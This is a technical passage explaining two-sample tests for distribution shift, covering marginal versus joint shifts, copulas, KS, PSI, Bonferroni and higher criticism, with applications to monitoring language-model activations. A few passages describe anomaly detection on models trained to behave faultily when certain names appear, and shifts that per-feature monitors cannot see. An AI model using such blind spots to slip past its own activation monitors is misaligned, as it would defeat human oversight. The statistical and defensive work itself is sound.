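# Per-feature and multivariate tests for distribution shift in high-dimensional data and model activations

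## Two-sample testing, and the difference between a marginal and a joint shift

A distribution shift is a change in the probability distribution that data come from. For example, a hospital may replace its scanner, a shop may open in a second country, or a chatbot's users may start writing in another language. The incoming data then differ from the data engineers used to build and test their model. The model usually gives no warning that some of its outputs are now wrong, so weeks can pass before anyone notices.

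A standard way to detect distribution shift is the two-sample test, which uses two samples to decide whether they come from the same distribution. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), an empirical comparison of detection methods, describes this as a mature science for single quantities. It describes best practice as an open question for data such as images, where each data point consists of thousands of numbers, called features. A distribution over many features can change in many ways. One that is easy to overlook is a change in how the features relate to each other while the distribution of each individual feature stays the same.

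### The parts of a test

The first sample contains n data points drawn from an unknown distribution P, and the second contains m data points drawn from an unknown distribution Q. The null hypothesis is that P = Q, and the test either rejects it (an alarm) or does not.

A two-sample test reduces both samples to one number, the test statistic, which should be small when P = Q and large otherwise. For a single feature, this could be the difference between the two averages. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, also for a single feature, uses the largest gap between the samples' cumulative distribution curves. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares many features at once, using the similarity between pairs of points.

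Two samples from the same distribution usually differ slightly by chance, so the test statistic has to be compared with the values that chance alone would produce. The p-value is the probability, if P = Q, of a statistic at least as large as the one observed. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the usual procedure, which is to choose a threshold α in advance, often 0.05, compute the statistic and its p-value, and reject the null hypothesis P = Q if the p-value is below α.

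The level of the test is the probability of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and this routine keeps it at or below α. An operator who runs one test a day at a level of 0.05 on stable data should expect about 18 false alarms a year. Power is the probability of an alarm when something did change. It depends on the size and kind of change, the number of data points and the choice of statistic. A useless test that always raises an alarm has perfect power, so comparing the power of two tests only makes sense when they have the same level.

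The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence that nothing changed, because the test may have had little power to detect the change.

### The permutation test

Computing a p-value requires knowing how the statistic behaves when P = Q, and for high-dimensional data nobody can usually work that out on paper. The permutation test gets round the problem by shuffling. Ramdas, Barber and colleagues (2022), in *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions*, trace the idea back nearly a century to the randomized experiments of the statistician Ronald Fisher. It takes four steps:

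1. Compute the statistic on the two samples as they stand.
2. Pool all n + m data points and drop the labels that record which sample each point came from.
3. Deal the pool out at random into a group of n and a group of m, compute the statistic again, and repeat this M times.
4. Count the shuffles whose statistic is at least as large as the original one. The p-value is (1 + count) / (1 + M).

If 12 of 999 shuffles produce a statistic at least as large as the original, the p-value is (12 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.013, and a test at level 0.05 rejects the null hypothesis.

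Shuffling the labels works because they carry no information if P = Q, so every way of assigning them to the pooled samples is equally likely. The original statistic then has the same distribution as the shuffled ones, and it lands among the top 5% at most 5% of the time. *The Earth Moves, But So Does the Bias* (2026) gives the full argument, which holds without approximation for any statistic, number of features and sample size.

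The "1 +" in the formula counts the original arrangement. Software that leaves it out can return a p-value of exactly zero, which is impossible when every arrangement is counted. According to *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016), the omission understates p-values by roughly one over the number of shuffles and often raises the false-alarm rate above the chosen level. Very small samples also limit how low the p-value can go. With three points in each sample, there are only 20 ways to divide the six points, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.05 however different the samples are.

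The argument requires the data points to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint probability. Independent draws meet this condition, but successive turns in a chatbot conversation generally do not, because each depends on what came before. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) stresses this difficulty for deployed systems.

The guarantee from shuffling covers only the false-alarm rate. If the statistic does not respond to the change that took place, the false-alarm rate will still be 5%, but the power will be about 5% too.

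### Marginal and joint distributions

A statistic responds to changes in the part of the distribution it measures. The marginal distribution of a feature is the distribution of that feature alone, which a histogram shows. The joint distribution covers all features together, including how they depend on one another. For two features, a scatter plot shows the joint distribution.

Two coins can show the difference between a marginal and a joint shift. If someone tosses two fair coins separately, each of the four possible results turns up a quarter of the time. If the coins are glued together so that they always land alike, two heads and two tails each turn up half the time, and the mixed results never do. The joint distribution has changed substantially, but someone who tallies only one coin will find half heads and half tails in both cases.

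The same thing happens with continuous features. Take two independent standard normal features, that is, bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1. Their scatter plot is a round cloud. Now give them a correlation of 0.8, where correlation measures on a scale from −1 to 1 how closely two features follow a straight line. The cloud narrows into an ellipse along the rising diagonal. For normal features with correlation ρ, the share of points with both values positive is 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π), which gives these figures:

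| Share of points with | Independent | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| both features positive | 25% | 39.8% |
| both features negative | 25% | 39.8% |
| feature 1 positive, feature 2 negative | 25% | 10.2% |
| feature 1 negative, feature 2 positive | 25% | 10.2% |
| feature 1 positive, whatever feature 2 is | 50% | 50% |

The last row describes a marginal, and it does not change. Neither does any other fact about feature 1 alone or feature 2 alone, because both histograms are the same bell curve before and after the shift. A shift that changes the joint distribution but no single feature's marginal is called a marginal-preserving shift.

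Such shifts can matter in practice. *Explanation Shift* (2023) contains a version with a correlation of 0.2, in which a model predicts the product of the two features plus some noise. When the correlation goes from 0 to 0.2, so does the average of that product, which means the target's distribution shifts even though neither feature's distribution does.

A result known as Sklar's theorem, after the mathematician Abe Sklar, makes the split between marginals and dependence exact. Write F(x₁, …, x_d) for the probability that every one of d features lies at or below its given value, and F₁, …, F_d for the same function of each feature alone. Then there is a function C, the copula, with

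F(x₁, …, x_d) = C(F₁(x₁), …, F_d(x_d)).

The copula is a joint distribution whose marginals are all uniform between 0 and 1. It is obtained by replacing each value with its percentile within its own feature. This flattens every histogram, so any pattern left in the scatter plot is dependence. *Sklar's Theorem and Quantum State Reconstruction from All-Context Dependence* (2026) summarizes this as "joint distribution = marginals + copula". Conversely, by Sklar's theorem, any copula combined with any set of marginals yields a valid joint distribution.

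A shift can therefore change either the marginals or the copula. A thermometer that starts reading two degrees too high changes a marginal but not the copula, because the order of its readings stays the same. The correlation in the table changes only the copula. Many real shifts presumably change both.

The marginals and the dependence between features separate cleanly only when every feature is continuous, a limitation that Geenens (2023), in *(Re-)reading Sklar (1959)*, thinks the textbooks underplay. For example, two yes-or-no features can occur together in at most 1% of inputs if each is present in 1%, but in up to half if each is present in half. The marginals limit how often the features can occur together, so the dependence can't be cleanly separated from them. Such data can still undergo shifts that preserve the marginals, as the coin example shows.

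### Activation vectors

Large language models produce high-dimensional data internally. A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token position, it maintains a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer adds an attention term, which brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward term, which the layer computes from that position alone. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update as the sum of the old list and these two terms. The list that a layer outputs for one token is an activation vector, and each number in it counts as one feature.

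A model's designers choose the length of the list, and they make it long because it has to hold everything the model passes from one layer to the next. The smaller of the two models in *Olmo 3* (2025) has 32 layers with a list of 4,096 numbers at each, or 131,072 numbers for every token it reads or writes. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports lists of 4,096 numbers for its Flash model and 7,168 for its Pro model.

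Turning activations into a sample for a test requires choosing a layer and a token position. The last token of the prompt is a common choice because only that position has access to the whole prompt, and *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) uses it too. Each prompt then contributes one data point with several thousand features.

### Comparing a window with a reference sample

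Xie argues that once a language model is in use, the main question is no longer whether an answer is good but whether the system's behavior has changed. Users come and go, the documents that the system looks up change, developers update the model, and some people try to abuse it. Activations are worth testing because, as long as the model stays fixed, an activation vector depends only on the text up to its token, so a change in the distribution of the vectors points to a change in the text that the model is handling. Xie would still start from the observable record of prompts and responses and treat internal representations as an optional refinement, partly because outsiders often cannot access them. Access is less of a problem for a company that runs its own model.

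Operators usually store a reference sample of data they consider normal and compare it with a window, the most recent batch. The reference can stay fixed or move along behind the window. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) used a fixed reference for a table of about 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol and a moving one for a set of smaller artificial streams. A moving reference detects changes relative to the recent past, but it can miss a slow drift because at each step the reference has drifted nearly as far as the window.

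Two-sample testing is a different task from scoring single inputs as anomalies, although both are called shift detection. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes anomaly scoring as a test on a sample of one, which checks whether the input came from P or from somewhere else. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried anomaly scoring on activations. They trained models to answer properly when a prompt contained certain names and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained others. Then they fitted detectors to activations from trusted prompts and scored new prompts one at a time. The detectors did well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks.

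A test on a window of inputs can detect a shift that no score for a single input could. If two coins are glued together so that they always match, a single toss of two heads looks the same as it would with separate coins, and only a run of tosses reveals the link. Conversely, a window of 1,000 prompts may contain one bizarre prompt and still come from an unchanged distribution. Rabanser and colleagues accordingly say that their framework cannot decide whether any given input is out of distribution.

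Windows also delay detection, because an operator has to wait for one to fill. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, compared both approaches on aerial photographs, with windows of 16, 32 and 64 images. Detection rates generally rose with window size. These rates are the share of shifted windows that set off an alarm, so they estimate power but not the false-alarm rate.

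### The correlated-pair example

We can compare tests by calculation in an artificial case. Suppose each data point has 4,096 features, the width of the smaller Olmo 3 model. Under P, the features are independent and standard normal. Q is the same except that features 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.8.

A point from Q is a point from P with feature 2 replaced by 0.8 times feature 1 plus 0.6 times the old feature 2. The new feature 2 has variance 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, so it is still standard normal. The shift therefore leaves every marginal unchanged and alters only the copula, which describes the dependence between features. Unlike the features of P, those of real activations depend on one another even before a shift, and their variances differ widely.

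Features 1 and 2 have the joint behavior shown in the table above, and the change is large if you know to test that pair. But 4,096 features form 8,386,560 pairs, and this is the only one whose correlation differs between P and Q.

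## What per-feature tests can and cannot detect

A per-feature test runs a two-sample test on each feature separately, then combines the results into one decision. It takes little compute even with thousands of features, and after an alarm an engineer can look up which feature changed. In the correlated-pair example, however, it raises an alarm no more often than it would if nothing had changed, even with more data.

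### Two common statistics

A sample's cumulative distribution curve, F̂(z), gives the share of values at or below z, so the gap that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test measures is

D = max over z of |F̂_P(z) − F̂_Q(z)|.

If P = Q and the feature is continuous, the distribution of D does not depend on the feature's distribution, so one threshold works for every feature. For large samples and a level of 0.05, the threshold is about 1.358 × √((n + m)/(nm)), or 0.061 with 1,000 points in each sample. Shifting a normal distribution by a fifth of its standard deviation produces a gap of about 0.08. The threshold shrinks as the samples grow, so with enough data the test detects any fixed change in a marginal, however small.

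The population stability index (PSI) is a common tool in credit scoring. A bank may have to wait 12 months to learn which of its new borrowers default. In the meantime it can check whether applicants still resemble the people whose records it used to build its model. du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, call the index "something of an industry standard" for this check. An analyst divides a feature's values into k groups, finds the shares p_j of the reference sample and q_j of the window that fall into group j, and computes

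PSI = Σ (p_j − q_j) ln(p_j / q_j).

The sum equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, added up in both directions. The usual rule of thumb, which *Metric Hub* (2026) repeats for medical data, treats values below 0.1 as a very slight shift and values above 0.2 as a significant one. These cut-offs ignore the sample size. When nothing has changed, the index averages about (k − 1)(1/n + 1/m) for k groups and samples of n and m points. With ten groups and 100 points in each sample, that comes to 0.18, almost a "significant" shift from chance alone. With 10,000 points in each, it is 0.002. Du Pisanie and colleagues find such rules hard to justify statistically, but they are also wary of p-values, because banks' samples are often so large that tests flag trivial differences.

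### What monitoring tools compute

Widely available monitoring tools rely on these statistics. According to its documentation, the library Evidently tests each column of a table separately. For numerical columns, it uses the KS test by default if the reference has at most 1,000 rows, and a distance with a fixed threshold of 0.1 if it has more. Users can add a rule for the whole dataset, such as declaring drift when at least half of the columns have drifted. With 4,096 features, that rule would not raise an alarm even if 2,047 of them had drifted.

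Databricks' *Data profiling metric tables* describes a drift table that holds a KS result and a PSI for each numeric column. Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning model monitoring* describes comparing each feature's recent values with a baseline for that feature, using metrics that include KS and PSI. DataRobot's interface offers only PSI, though programmers can use other measures.

Some libraries apply the same method to features that a neural network has computed. The detector in Seldon's *Kolmogorov-Smirnov* documentation runs a KS test on every feature and combines the p-values. Seldon suggests using it on text embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. DataEval demonstrates a similar detector on image embeddings. KS and PSI can also be used to monitor a language model's answers. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) includes both in a protocol for auditing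 the brands that chatbots recommend, to check whether the recommendations drift over time.

For tables of numbers, all of the defaults above test one feature at a time. Some of these tools go beyond single columns for other data, such as Evidently, which trains a classifier to compare samples of text.

### The exact limit

If a shift preserves the marginals and the data points are independent, the window's values of any one feature come from the same distribution as the reference's values. Any statistic that uses only that feature, such as KS, PSI or a difference in means, therefore has the same distribution as it would under the null hypothesis.

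A marginal-preserving shift leaves the distribution of every feature unchanged, so each per-feature test raises an alarm with probability at most its level. The usual way to combine d tests is the Bonferroni correction, which runs each at level α/d. The probability of at least one alarm is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, so it can't exceed d × α/d = α, however the features depend on one another. The combined test therefore has power at most α against such a shift at every sample size.

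In the correlated-pair example with α = 0.05, the alarm rate before the shift is 4.88%, assuming each of the 4,096 tests has exactly its nominal level. The shift can change how often two of the tests raise alarms together, which changes the overall rate by at most about a thousandth of a percentage point. Rules that add up evidence across features, rather than looking for one extreme result, can be slightly more sensitive to dependence, but this makes no practical difference when only one pair among 4,096 features is altered.

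Pullu and colleagues observed this limit in an experiment with 20 artificial data streams from five families. In each stream, the rule that assigns labels changes while the distribution of the features stays fixed. Single-feature tests such as PSI detected nothing in four families, and succeeded in the fifth only because the data generator incidentally rescaled a column. Kernel and projection tests, which received the features and the label together, detected the change in all five families.

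The researchers also gave the label to a per-feature KS test as an extra column. That test detected the shift in three families and failed completely in the other two, presumably because in those two the overall share of each label stayed the same and only its link to the features changed. Even the joint tests needed the label, because the features' joint distribution did not change and no test on the features alone could have detected the shift. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) lists this as a basic blind spot of monitoring a model's inputs.

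### Beyond correlation

One fix is to test pairs of features too. Comparing each pair's correlation between the two samples would reveal the altered pair with about 90 points in each sample, even with the significance level divided among more than 8 million tests, because a correlation of 0.8 is so large. But two features can become dependent without their correlation changing.

Suppose features 1 and 2 start out independent and standard normal. After the shift, whenever feature 1 is among its most extreme 1% of values in either direction, feature 2 takes a value of the same size, with its sign decided by a coin toss. Otherwise, feature 2 takes a value from its own middle 99%, independently of feature 1. Both histograms are unchanged, and the correlation is still zero because the random signs cancel out. But the two features are now extreme together in 1 point out of 100 instead of 1 in 10,000.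 This tendency for extremes to occur together is called tail dependence.

A comparison of the two features' full scatter plots would still reveal this shift. With three features, even that can fail. Take three fair coins, which under P are independent, so that each of the eight possible results has probability 1/8. Under Q, only the results with an even number of heads occur:

| Coin 1 | Coin 2 | Coin 3 | Probability under P | Probability under Q |
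|---|---|---|---|---|
| tails | tails | tails | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| heads | heads | tails | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| heads | tails | heads | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| tails | heads | heads | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| any result with an odd number of heads | | | 1/8 each | 0 |

If three fair coins are constrained to show an even number of heads, each coin still lands heads half the time, and any two still show each of their four combinations a quarter of the time, as independent coins would. But any two coins now determine the third. With k coins, the same parity constraint leaves the joint distribution of every group of k − 1 coins unchanged.

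The same construction works for continuous features. If we draw three independent standard normal features and keep only the draws whose product is positive, each feature is still standard normal and each pair is still independent, so the covariance matrix does not change. A monitor could also test triples, but 4,096 features form about 11.4 billion of them, and these tests would still miss a parity constraint on four features.

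### Rotating the features

Whether a shift preserves the marginals depends on the choice of features. In the correlated-pair example, we can replace features 1 and 2 with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2. This rotates the scatter plot by 45 degrees without losing any information. Before the shift, both new features have variance 1. After it, the sum has variance 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 and the difference has variance 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and the two are uncorrelated. The whole change is now in the marginals, where a per-feature test can detect it.

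The shift is easier to detect in the difference than in the sum. It changes the cumulative distribution of the difference by up to 0.185, and that of the sum by up to 0.071. If 4,096 KS tests share a significance level of 0.05, the gap for the difference exceeds the threshold once each sample has about 350 points, while the gap for the sum requires about 2,400.

In *Which principal components are most sensitive to distributional changes?* (2019), Tveten studied this pattern more generally. Principal components are the directions along which a dataset varies most, next most and so on. Tveten proved that, for two correlated normal features, a change in their correlation shows up most strongly in the direction that varied least before the change, unless the correlation reverses sign and becomes stronger. In simulations with 20 and 100 features, the least-varying directions were again the most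 sensitive on average, but results differed a lot from case to case. A follow-up, *Online Detection of Sparse Changes in High-Dimensional Data Streams Using Tailored Projections* (2019), therefore simulates many possible changes in advance and ranks the directions by how sensitive they are to those changes.

However, per-feature tests can miss some shifts under any rotation. If the original features are the sum and the difference, a change in their variances from 1 and 1 to 1.8 and 0.2 is easy to detect. Rotating the features by 45 degrees turns this into a change in correlation that leaves both marginals unchanged.

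*Multivariate Drift Detection*, from the documentation of another monitoring tool, NannyML, shows both the problem and a partial remedy. In its artificial "butterfly" dataset, two features have a strong positive correlation until a 90-degree rotation makes it negative. NannyML's KS test on each feature shows no change. NannyML then finds the reference sample's principal components, keeps enough of them to account for 65% of the variance, and measures the distance between each data point and its reconstruction from those components. The average distance rises sharply after the rotation because the new points are spread perpendicular to the direction that the compression keeps.

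That success depends on the strong correlation in the reference sample. In the correlated-pair example, the reference features are independent and have equal variances, so every direction has the same variance. Given a large reference sample, the compression would keep about 2,660 of the 4,096 directions, and the choice would be essentially arbitrary. The shift would then typically change the average squared loss by less than one part in 100,000, far less than that average varies randomly between windows of 1,000 points.

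### Searching for a direction that shows the change

Adding and subtracting features 1 and 2 only helps someone who already suspects that pair, but the Cramér–Wold theorem suggests a more general approach. A projection onto a direction is a weighted sum of the features, so it reduces each data point to one number. By the theorem, two distributions are identical if they have the same projection onto every direction. Any shift must therefore change at least one projection, and a single-feature test can be run on that projection.

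A stronger version applies when extreme values are rare enough, as they are in normal distributions. *Application of the Cramér-Wold theorem to testing for invariance under group actions* (2021) explains that if two such distributions P and Q differ, their projections onto a randomly chosen direction also differ with probability one. In the parity-constrained coins, for example, the total number of heads is a projection that reveals the shift. It has the same mean and variance as before, but it can now only be 0 or 2, which opens a gap of 0.25 between the cumulative curves.

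The theorem does not guarantee a large difference. Let u be a direction of length 1, with weights u₁ and u₂ on the correlated features. The variance of the projection changes from 1 to 1 + 1.6 u₁u₂. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction spreads its weight over all the features, so u₁u₂ is typically about 1/4,096 in size and the variance changes by about 0.04%. Each sample would need about 100 million points for that change to reach two standard errors. Trying many directions helps only a little, because even the best of a million random ones would typically show a change of about 0.5%.

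Random projections can also dilute a change that is easy to detect in the original features. When Pullu and colleagues added noise to every image in a test set, the per-pixel KS test typically detected it with 50 images, while the same test on 32 sparse random projections typically needed 10,000.

Another option is to test a systematic list of directions. An elliptical distribution is one whose contours of equal density are ellipses or their higher-dimensional equivalents, as with the normal distribution. Fraiman, Moreno and Ransford (2022), in *A Cramér–Wold theorem for elliptical distributions*, prove that two elliptical distributions over d features are the same if they have the same projections onto (d² + d)/2 suitable directions. One suitable set consists of every single feature and the sum of every pair, which makes 8,390,656 directions for 4,096 features. No shorter list is enough,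 because some elliptical shift would leave every projection on it unchanged. For distributions in general, no finite list is enough. Fraiman and colleagues cite constructions in which a normal distribution and a non-elliptical one agree on any finite set of projections chosen in advance, even projections that remove only one of the d dimensions.

The remaining option is to choose the direction using the new data. After the shift, the true covariance matrix has one direction with variance 1.8, one with 0.2 and 4,094 with variance 1. Principal component analysis can find the pair only if the window is large enough, because random variation alone makes some directions look unusually variable in a small sample. Random matrix theory gives a threshold for this setting, known as the spiked-covariance model. With n points in d dimensions, a direction with variance 1 + s is distinguishable from noise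 only if s is greater than √(d/n). For s = 0.8 and d = 4,096, the window needs more than d/0.64 = 6,400 points. With fewer, the leading component is nearly unrelated to the pair.

A scan of all correlations needs only 90 points because it considers just pairs of features and only two features are involved, whereas principal component analysis searches every possible mixture of 4,096 features. Neither method would detect coinciding extremes or the parity constraint on normal features, since these changes leave the covariance matrix unchanged. An operator who finds a direction in the new data must also test it on separate data points, because a direction chosen for looking unusual will look unusual in the data used to find it.

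### How common are marginal-preserving shifts?

This is a practical problem only if dependence between features changes in real data, if it sometimes changes without visibly shifting the marginals, and if those changes matter. Few people would dispute that dependence changes. Stock prices, for instance, tend to move together more closely in a crisis.

Such a change can shift the quantity that a model predicts, as in the earlier example of a product of two features, and it can also change the model's decisions. Suppose a model adds two standard normal risk factors and flags every case with a total above 3. It flags 1.7% of cases when the factors are independent and 5.7% when their correlation rises to 0.8, although neither factor's distribution has changed. *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (2021) contains a similar example with three features. Credit scoring is exposed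 to this problem because, although standard advice is to keep only one of two highly correlated attributes in the model, the PSI checks that follow would not show if two of the remaining attributes later became correlated.

In the example with two risk factors, an operator could detect the change by also monitoring the model's output, as Microsoft's tool allows. The output is a well-chosen projection of the features because it is the one that affects decisions. However, monitoring it can fail to give early warning. *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* describes a face-detection camera that slowly rotates on a failing hinge, where a robust model's predictions stay the same until the distortion becomes too great.

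The more doubtful assumption is that the marginals don't change. A new scanner or a new user population affects many features at once, so all 4,096 histograms would stay the same only by a remarkable coincidence. Even in the stock market crisis, the marginals change along with the correlations, because prices swing more widely. Rabanser and colleagues speculate that, without an adversary, shifts that a test misses in this way "may be exceedingly unlikely". They were discussing methods that compress the data before testing it, but keeping only the marginals discards information in much the same way.

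Results from Trendyol's real customer data give this reply little support. On that data, the per-feature KS test of Pullu and colleagues raised an alarm at every position in the stream, including the positions before the researchers had added any artificial drift. They trace the alarms to columns that resemble ID numbers, combined with a sampling scheme that took the first rows of each stretch of data instead of random ones. The marginals differed for a reason that had little to do with drift, and because the alarm was constant, it couldn't be used to detect when something else changed.

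Some ordinary causes of shift preserve marginals exactly. If a faulty database query attaches one column's values to the wrong rows, that column's histogram stays the same, but its relationship to every other column disappears. Software that rescales each feature to a standard histogram in every batch also removes any change in the marginals and leaves only changes in dependence between features.

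Adversaries can also cause shifts that barely affect the distribution of any single pixel. In their reproduction of an earlier image benchmark, Pullu and colleagues included images with small alterations designed to fool a classifier. With 1,000 color photographs, the per-pixel KS test detected none of these shifts, and a kernel test on all pixels together detected only 7%, so a shift that per-feature tests miss may also be hard for joint tests to detect.

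A shift can escape per-feature tests even if it changes the marginals slightly. *Adversarial Learning for Feature Shift Detection and Correction* (2023) defines a correlation shift as one in which each marginal changes by no more than some small tolerance. Suppose that in the correlated-pair example the mean of feature 1 also moves by a twentieth of a standard deviation. With the significance level split among 4,096 KS tests, each sample would need about 30,000 points before the tests were likely to detect that move. The change in correlation is large enough to detect with 90 points per sample.

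Documented natural cases are scarce. The butterfly dataset, the label streams and the three-feature example are all artificial. This is weak evidence that natural cases are rare, though, because a team that monitors only marginals could not notice one. Keeping the marginals of thousands of features exactly the same probably does require a bug, a rescaling step or an adversary. A large change in dependence alongside small or routine changes in the marginals seems much more plausible. Rabanser and colleagues point out that distributions shift constantly in practice and that many of these shifts are harmless. An operator who receives marginal alarms every week will eventually raise the thresholds, and can then miss a change in dependence even if some of the marginals moved with it.

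## How multiple testing reduces power

If 4,096 tests each run at level 0.05 and nothing has changed, about 205 of them will reject. If the features are independent, the chance that no test rejects is about 1 in 10⁹¹. Each test therefore needs a stricter threshold, which reduces power modestly when a few features shift a lot but severely when many features shift a little.

### What the Bonferroni correction costs

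The Bonferroni correction runs each of d tests at level α/d, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below α however the features depend on one another. Rabanser and colleagues chose it because less conservative ways of combining p-values usually require assumptions about that dependence. With 4,096 features and α = 0.05, the correction raises an alarm only if at least one feature has a p-value below about 0.000012.

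For the KS test, we can work out the cost from a bound on the false-alarm probability. Let K be the gap D multiplied by √(nm/(n + m)), which removes the effect of the sample sizes. When P = Q,

P(K ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2t²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to α/d and solving for t gives the threshold √(ln(2d/α)/2). This formula is safe to use even for probabilities as small as 0.000012, where large-sample formulas can be unreliable. Wei and Dudley (2011), in *Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz Inequalities for the Two-sample Case*, proved that the bound holds for two samples of equal size with at least 458 points each. With 100 points each, the true probability is less than 1.003 times the bound.

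The table shows how the threshold grows. Its last column gives the sample size at which a shift of 0.2 standard deviations in one feature produces a gap equal to the threshold. At about that sample size, the test becomes more likely than not to detect the shift.

| Features tested | Level of each test | Threshold for K | Points per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.36 | 580 |
| 4,096 (one layer) | 0.000012 | 2.45 | 1,890 |
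| 131,072 (32 layers) | 0.0000004 | 2.78 | 2,440 |

Monitoring a whole layer takes about 3.3 times as many data points as monitoring only the one feature that shifts, and monitoring 32 layers takes about 4.2 times as many. The required number of points grows slowly because it depends only on the logarithm of the number of features. An operator who can collect a few thousand data points has enough to apply the correction.

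Rabanser and colleagues found a real shift between the training and test sets of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels per image. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right than those in the test set. A KS comparison of the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the Bonferroni threshold of about 6 × 10⁻⁵. In their simulated shifts, the correction reduced power less than they had expected. Per-pixel KS tests with the correction detected 54% of shifts from 1,000 images, and a kernel test on all pixels together detected 55%.

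### Sparse and dense shifts

A shift is sparse if it is concentrated in a few features and dense if it is spread thinly over many. Bonferroni-corrected tests do badly on dense shifts because they detect a shift only if at least one feature looks extreme by itself.

Suppose we have two samples of 1,000 points each, with 4,096 independent features, and the mean of every feature shifts by slightly more than a hundredth of a standard deviation between them. Let z be the shift in a feature's mean divided by the standard error of the difference between the two sample averages. Here z is about 0.237, far too small to notice in any one feature.

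A sum-of-squares test can still detect the shift. It divides each feature's difference in averages by its standard error, squares the results and adds them up. Without a shift, the total averages 4,096 with a standard deviation of about 91. The shift raises that average by 4,096 × 0.237², or about 230, which is enough for 80% power. Bonferroni-corrected tests of the same differences have about 8% power, barely above their false-alarm rate, and would need about 18 times as many points to reach 80%.

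The ranking reverses when the shift is sparse. If only one feature shifts, the sum-of-squares test needs nearly nine times as many points as Bonferroni, because random variation in the other 4,095 features hides the change. The next table gives the z that each shifted feature needs for 80% power at level 0.05 in a test of 4,096 independent features.

| Features that shift | Bonferroni | Sum of squares |
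|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | 15.2 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 0.48 |
| 4,096 | 1.0 | 0.24 |

The two tests break even at around 30 shifted features.

The same pattern holds in general. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) compares the two approaches as the number of features d grows. To detect a single shifted feature, a test based on the largest z needs a shift of around √(2 ln d), while a sum-of-squares test needs one of order d^(1/4). Ignoring constants, these shifts are 4.1 and 8 for one layer of 4,096 features, and 4.9 and 19 for all 32 layers. The paper also proves that the sum of squares is essentially optimal if at least about √d features shift, and that the largest z is optimal if at most about d^(1/4) do. For 4,096 features, these limits are 64 and 8, but they are only a rough guide because they describe behavior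 as d goes to infinity.

An operator rarely knows in advance which kind of shift to expect. A broken sensor affects one column, whereas a new user population probably affects nearly all of them a little. Whether a shift affects few or many features also depends on how the features are chosen. In the dense example, the small shifts in all 4,096 features add up to a shift of 0.68 standard deviations along the direction that weights every feature equally. Someone who knew that direction beforehand could test it alone and would need only about 34 points in each sample.

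### Holm's method and the false discovery rate

Bonferroni is the simplest correction, and some others reject more often. Holm's method sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with α/d, the next with α/(d − 1), and so on, stopping at the first one that fails. It keeps the probability of any false rejection below α under any dependence, and it can flag more features than Bonferroni. But both methods flag at least one feature exactly when the smallest p-value is below α/d, so they are equivalent for an operator who only wants to know whether anything changed.

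The false discovery rate, the expected share of false rejections among all rejections, is a looser standard. An operator who controls it at 5% accepts that a few of the flagged features may not have changed. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most αk/d, then flags the features with the k smallest p-values. After an alarm, this gives an engineer a list of features to inspect.

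The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is only slightly more sensitive than Bonferroni for detecting whether any shift has occurred. At α = 0.05, it flags something only if at least 20 times as many p-values fall below some cut-off as chance would produce. In the dense example, that ratio is only about 1.5 at a cut-off of 0.0001. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, prove that for large numbers of independent tests the procedure detects the same range of sparse shifts as Bonferroni.

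The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure's usual guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively dependent in certain ways. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version allows any dependence but divides α by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/d, which is about 8.9 for 4,096 features. This makes it stricter than Bonferroni when only one feature has shifted.

### Higher criticism

Higher criticism uses the number of small p-values, not only the size of the smallest one. Donoho and Jin trace the idea to a story that the statistician John Tukey told students in 1976, in which a psychologist runs 250 tests and finds 11 significant at the 5% level. A senior colleague points out that 12.5 would be expected by chance alone.

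Tukey proposed measuring the excess of significant results in standard deviations. Donoho and Jin extended this to a whole range of cut-offs t, taking the largest excess:

HC = max over t of √d × (share of p-values below t − t) / √(t(1 − t)).

One of their simulations shows why this helps. It has a million independent tests, 1,000 of which have a mean shifted upwards by about 2.04 standard errors. Chance alone produces values of around 5 among a million tests, so most of the shifted tests do not stand out, and a Bonferroni test has only about 42% power. But about 44 tests should exceed 4.07, which is 4.3 standard deviations more than the 23 expected by chance.

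The best cut-off in this example is twice the size of the shift. Few tests of shifted features exceed it, but as the cut-off rises, the number of unshifted features above it falls even faster. An operator doesn't need to know the best cut-off, because HC tries them all.

Donoho and Jin describe exactly when detection is possible. Suppose d^(1−β) of the d features shift, each with z = √(2r ln d). As d grows, the most powerful test possible succeeds if r is above a boundary and fails if it is below:

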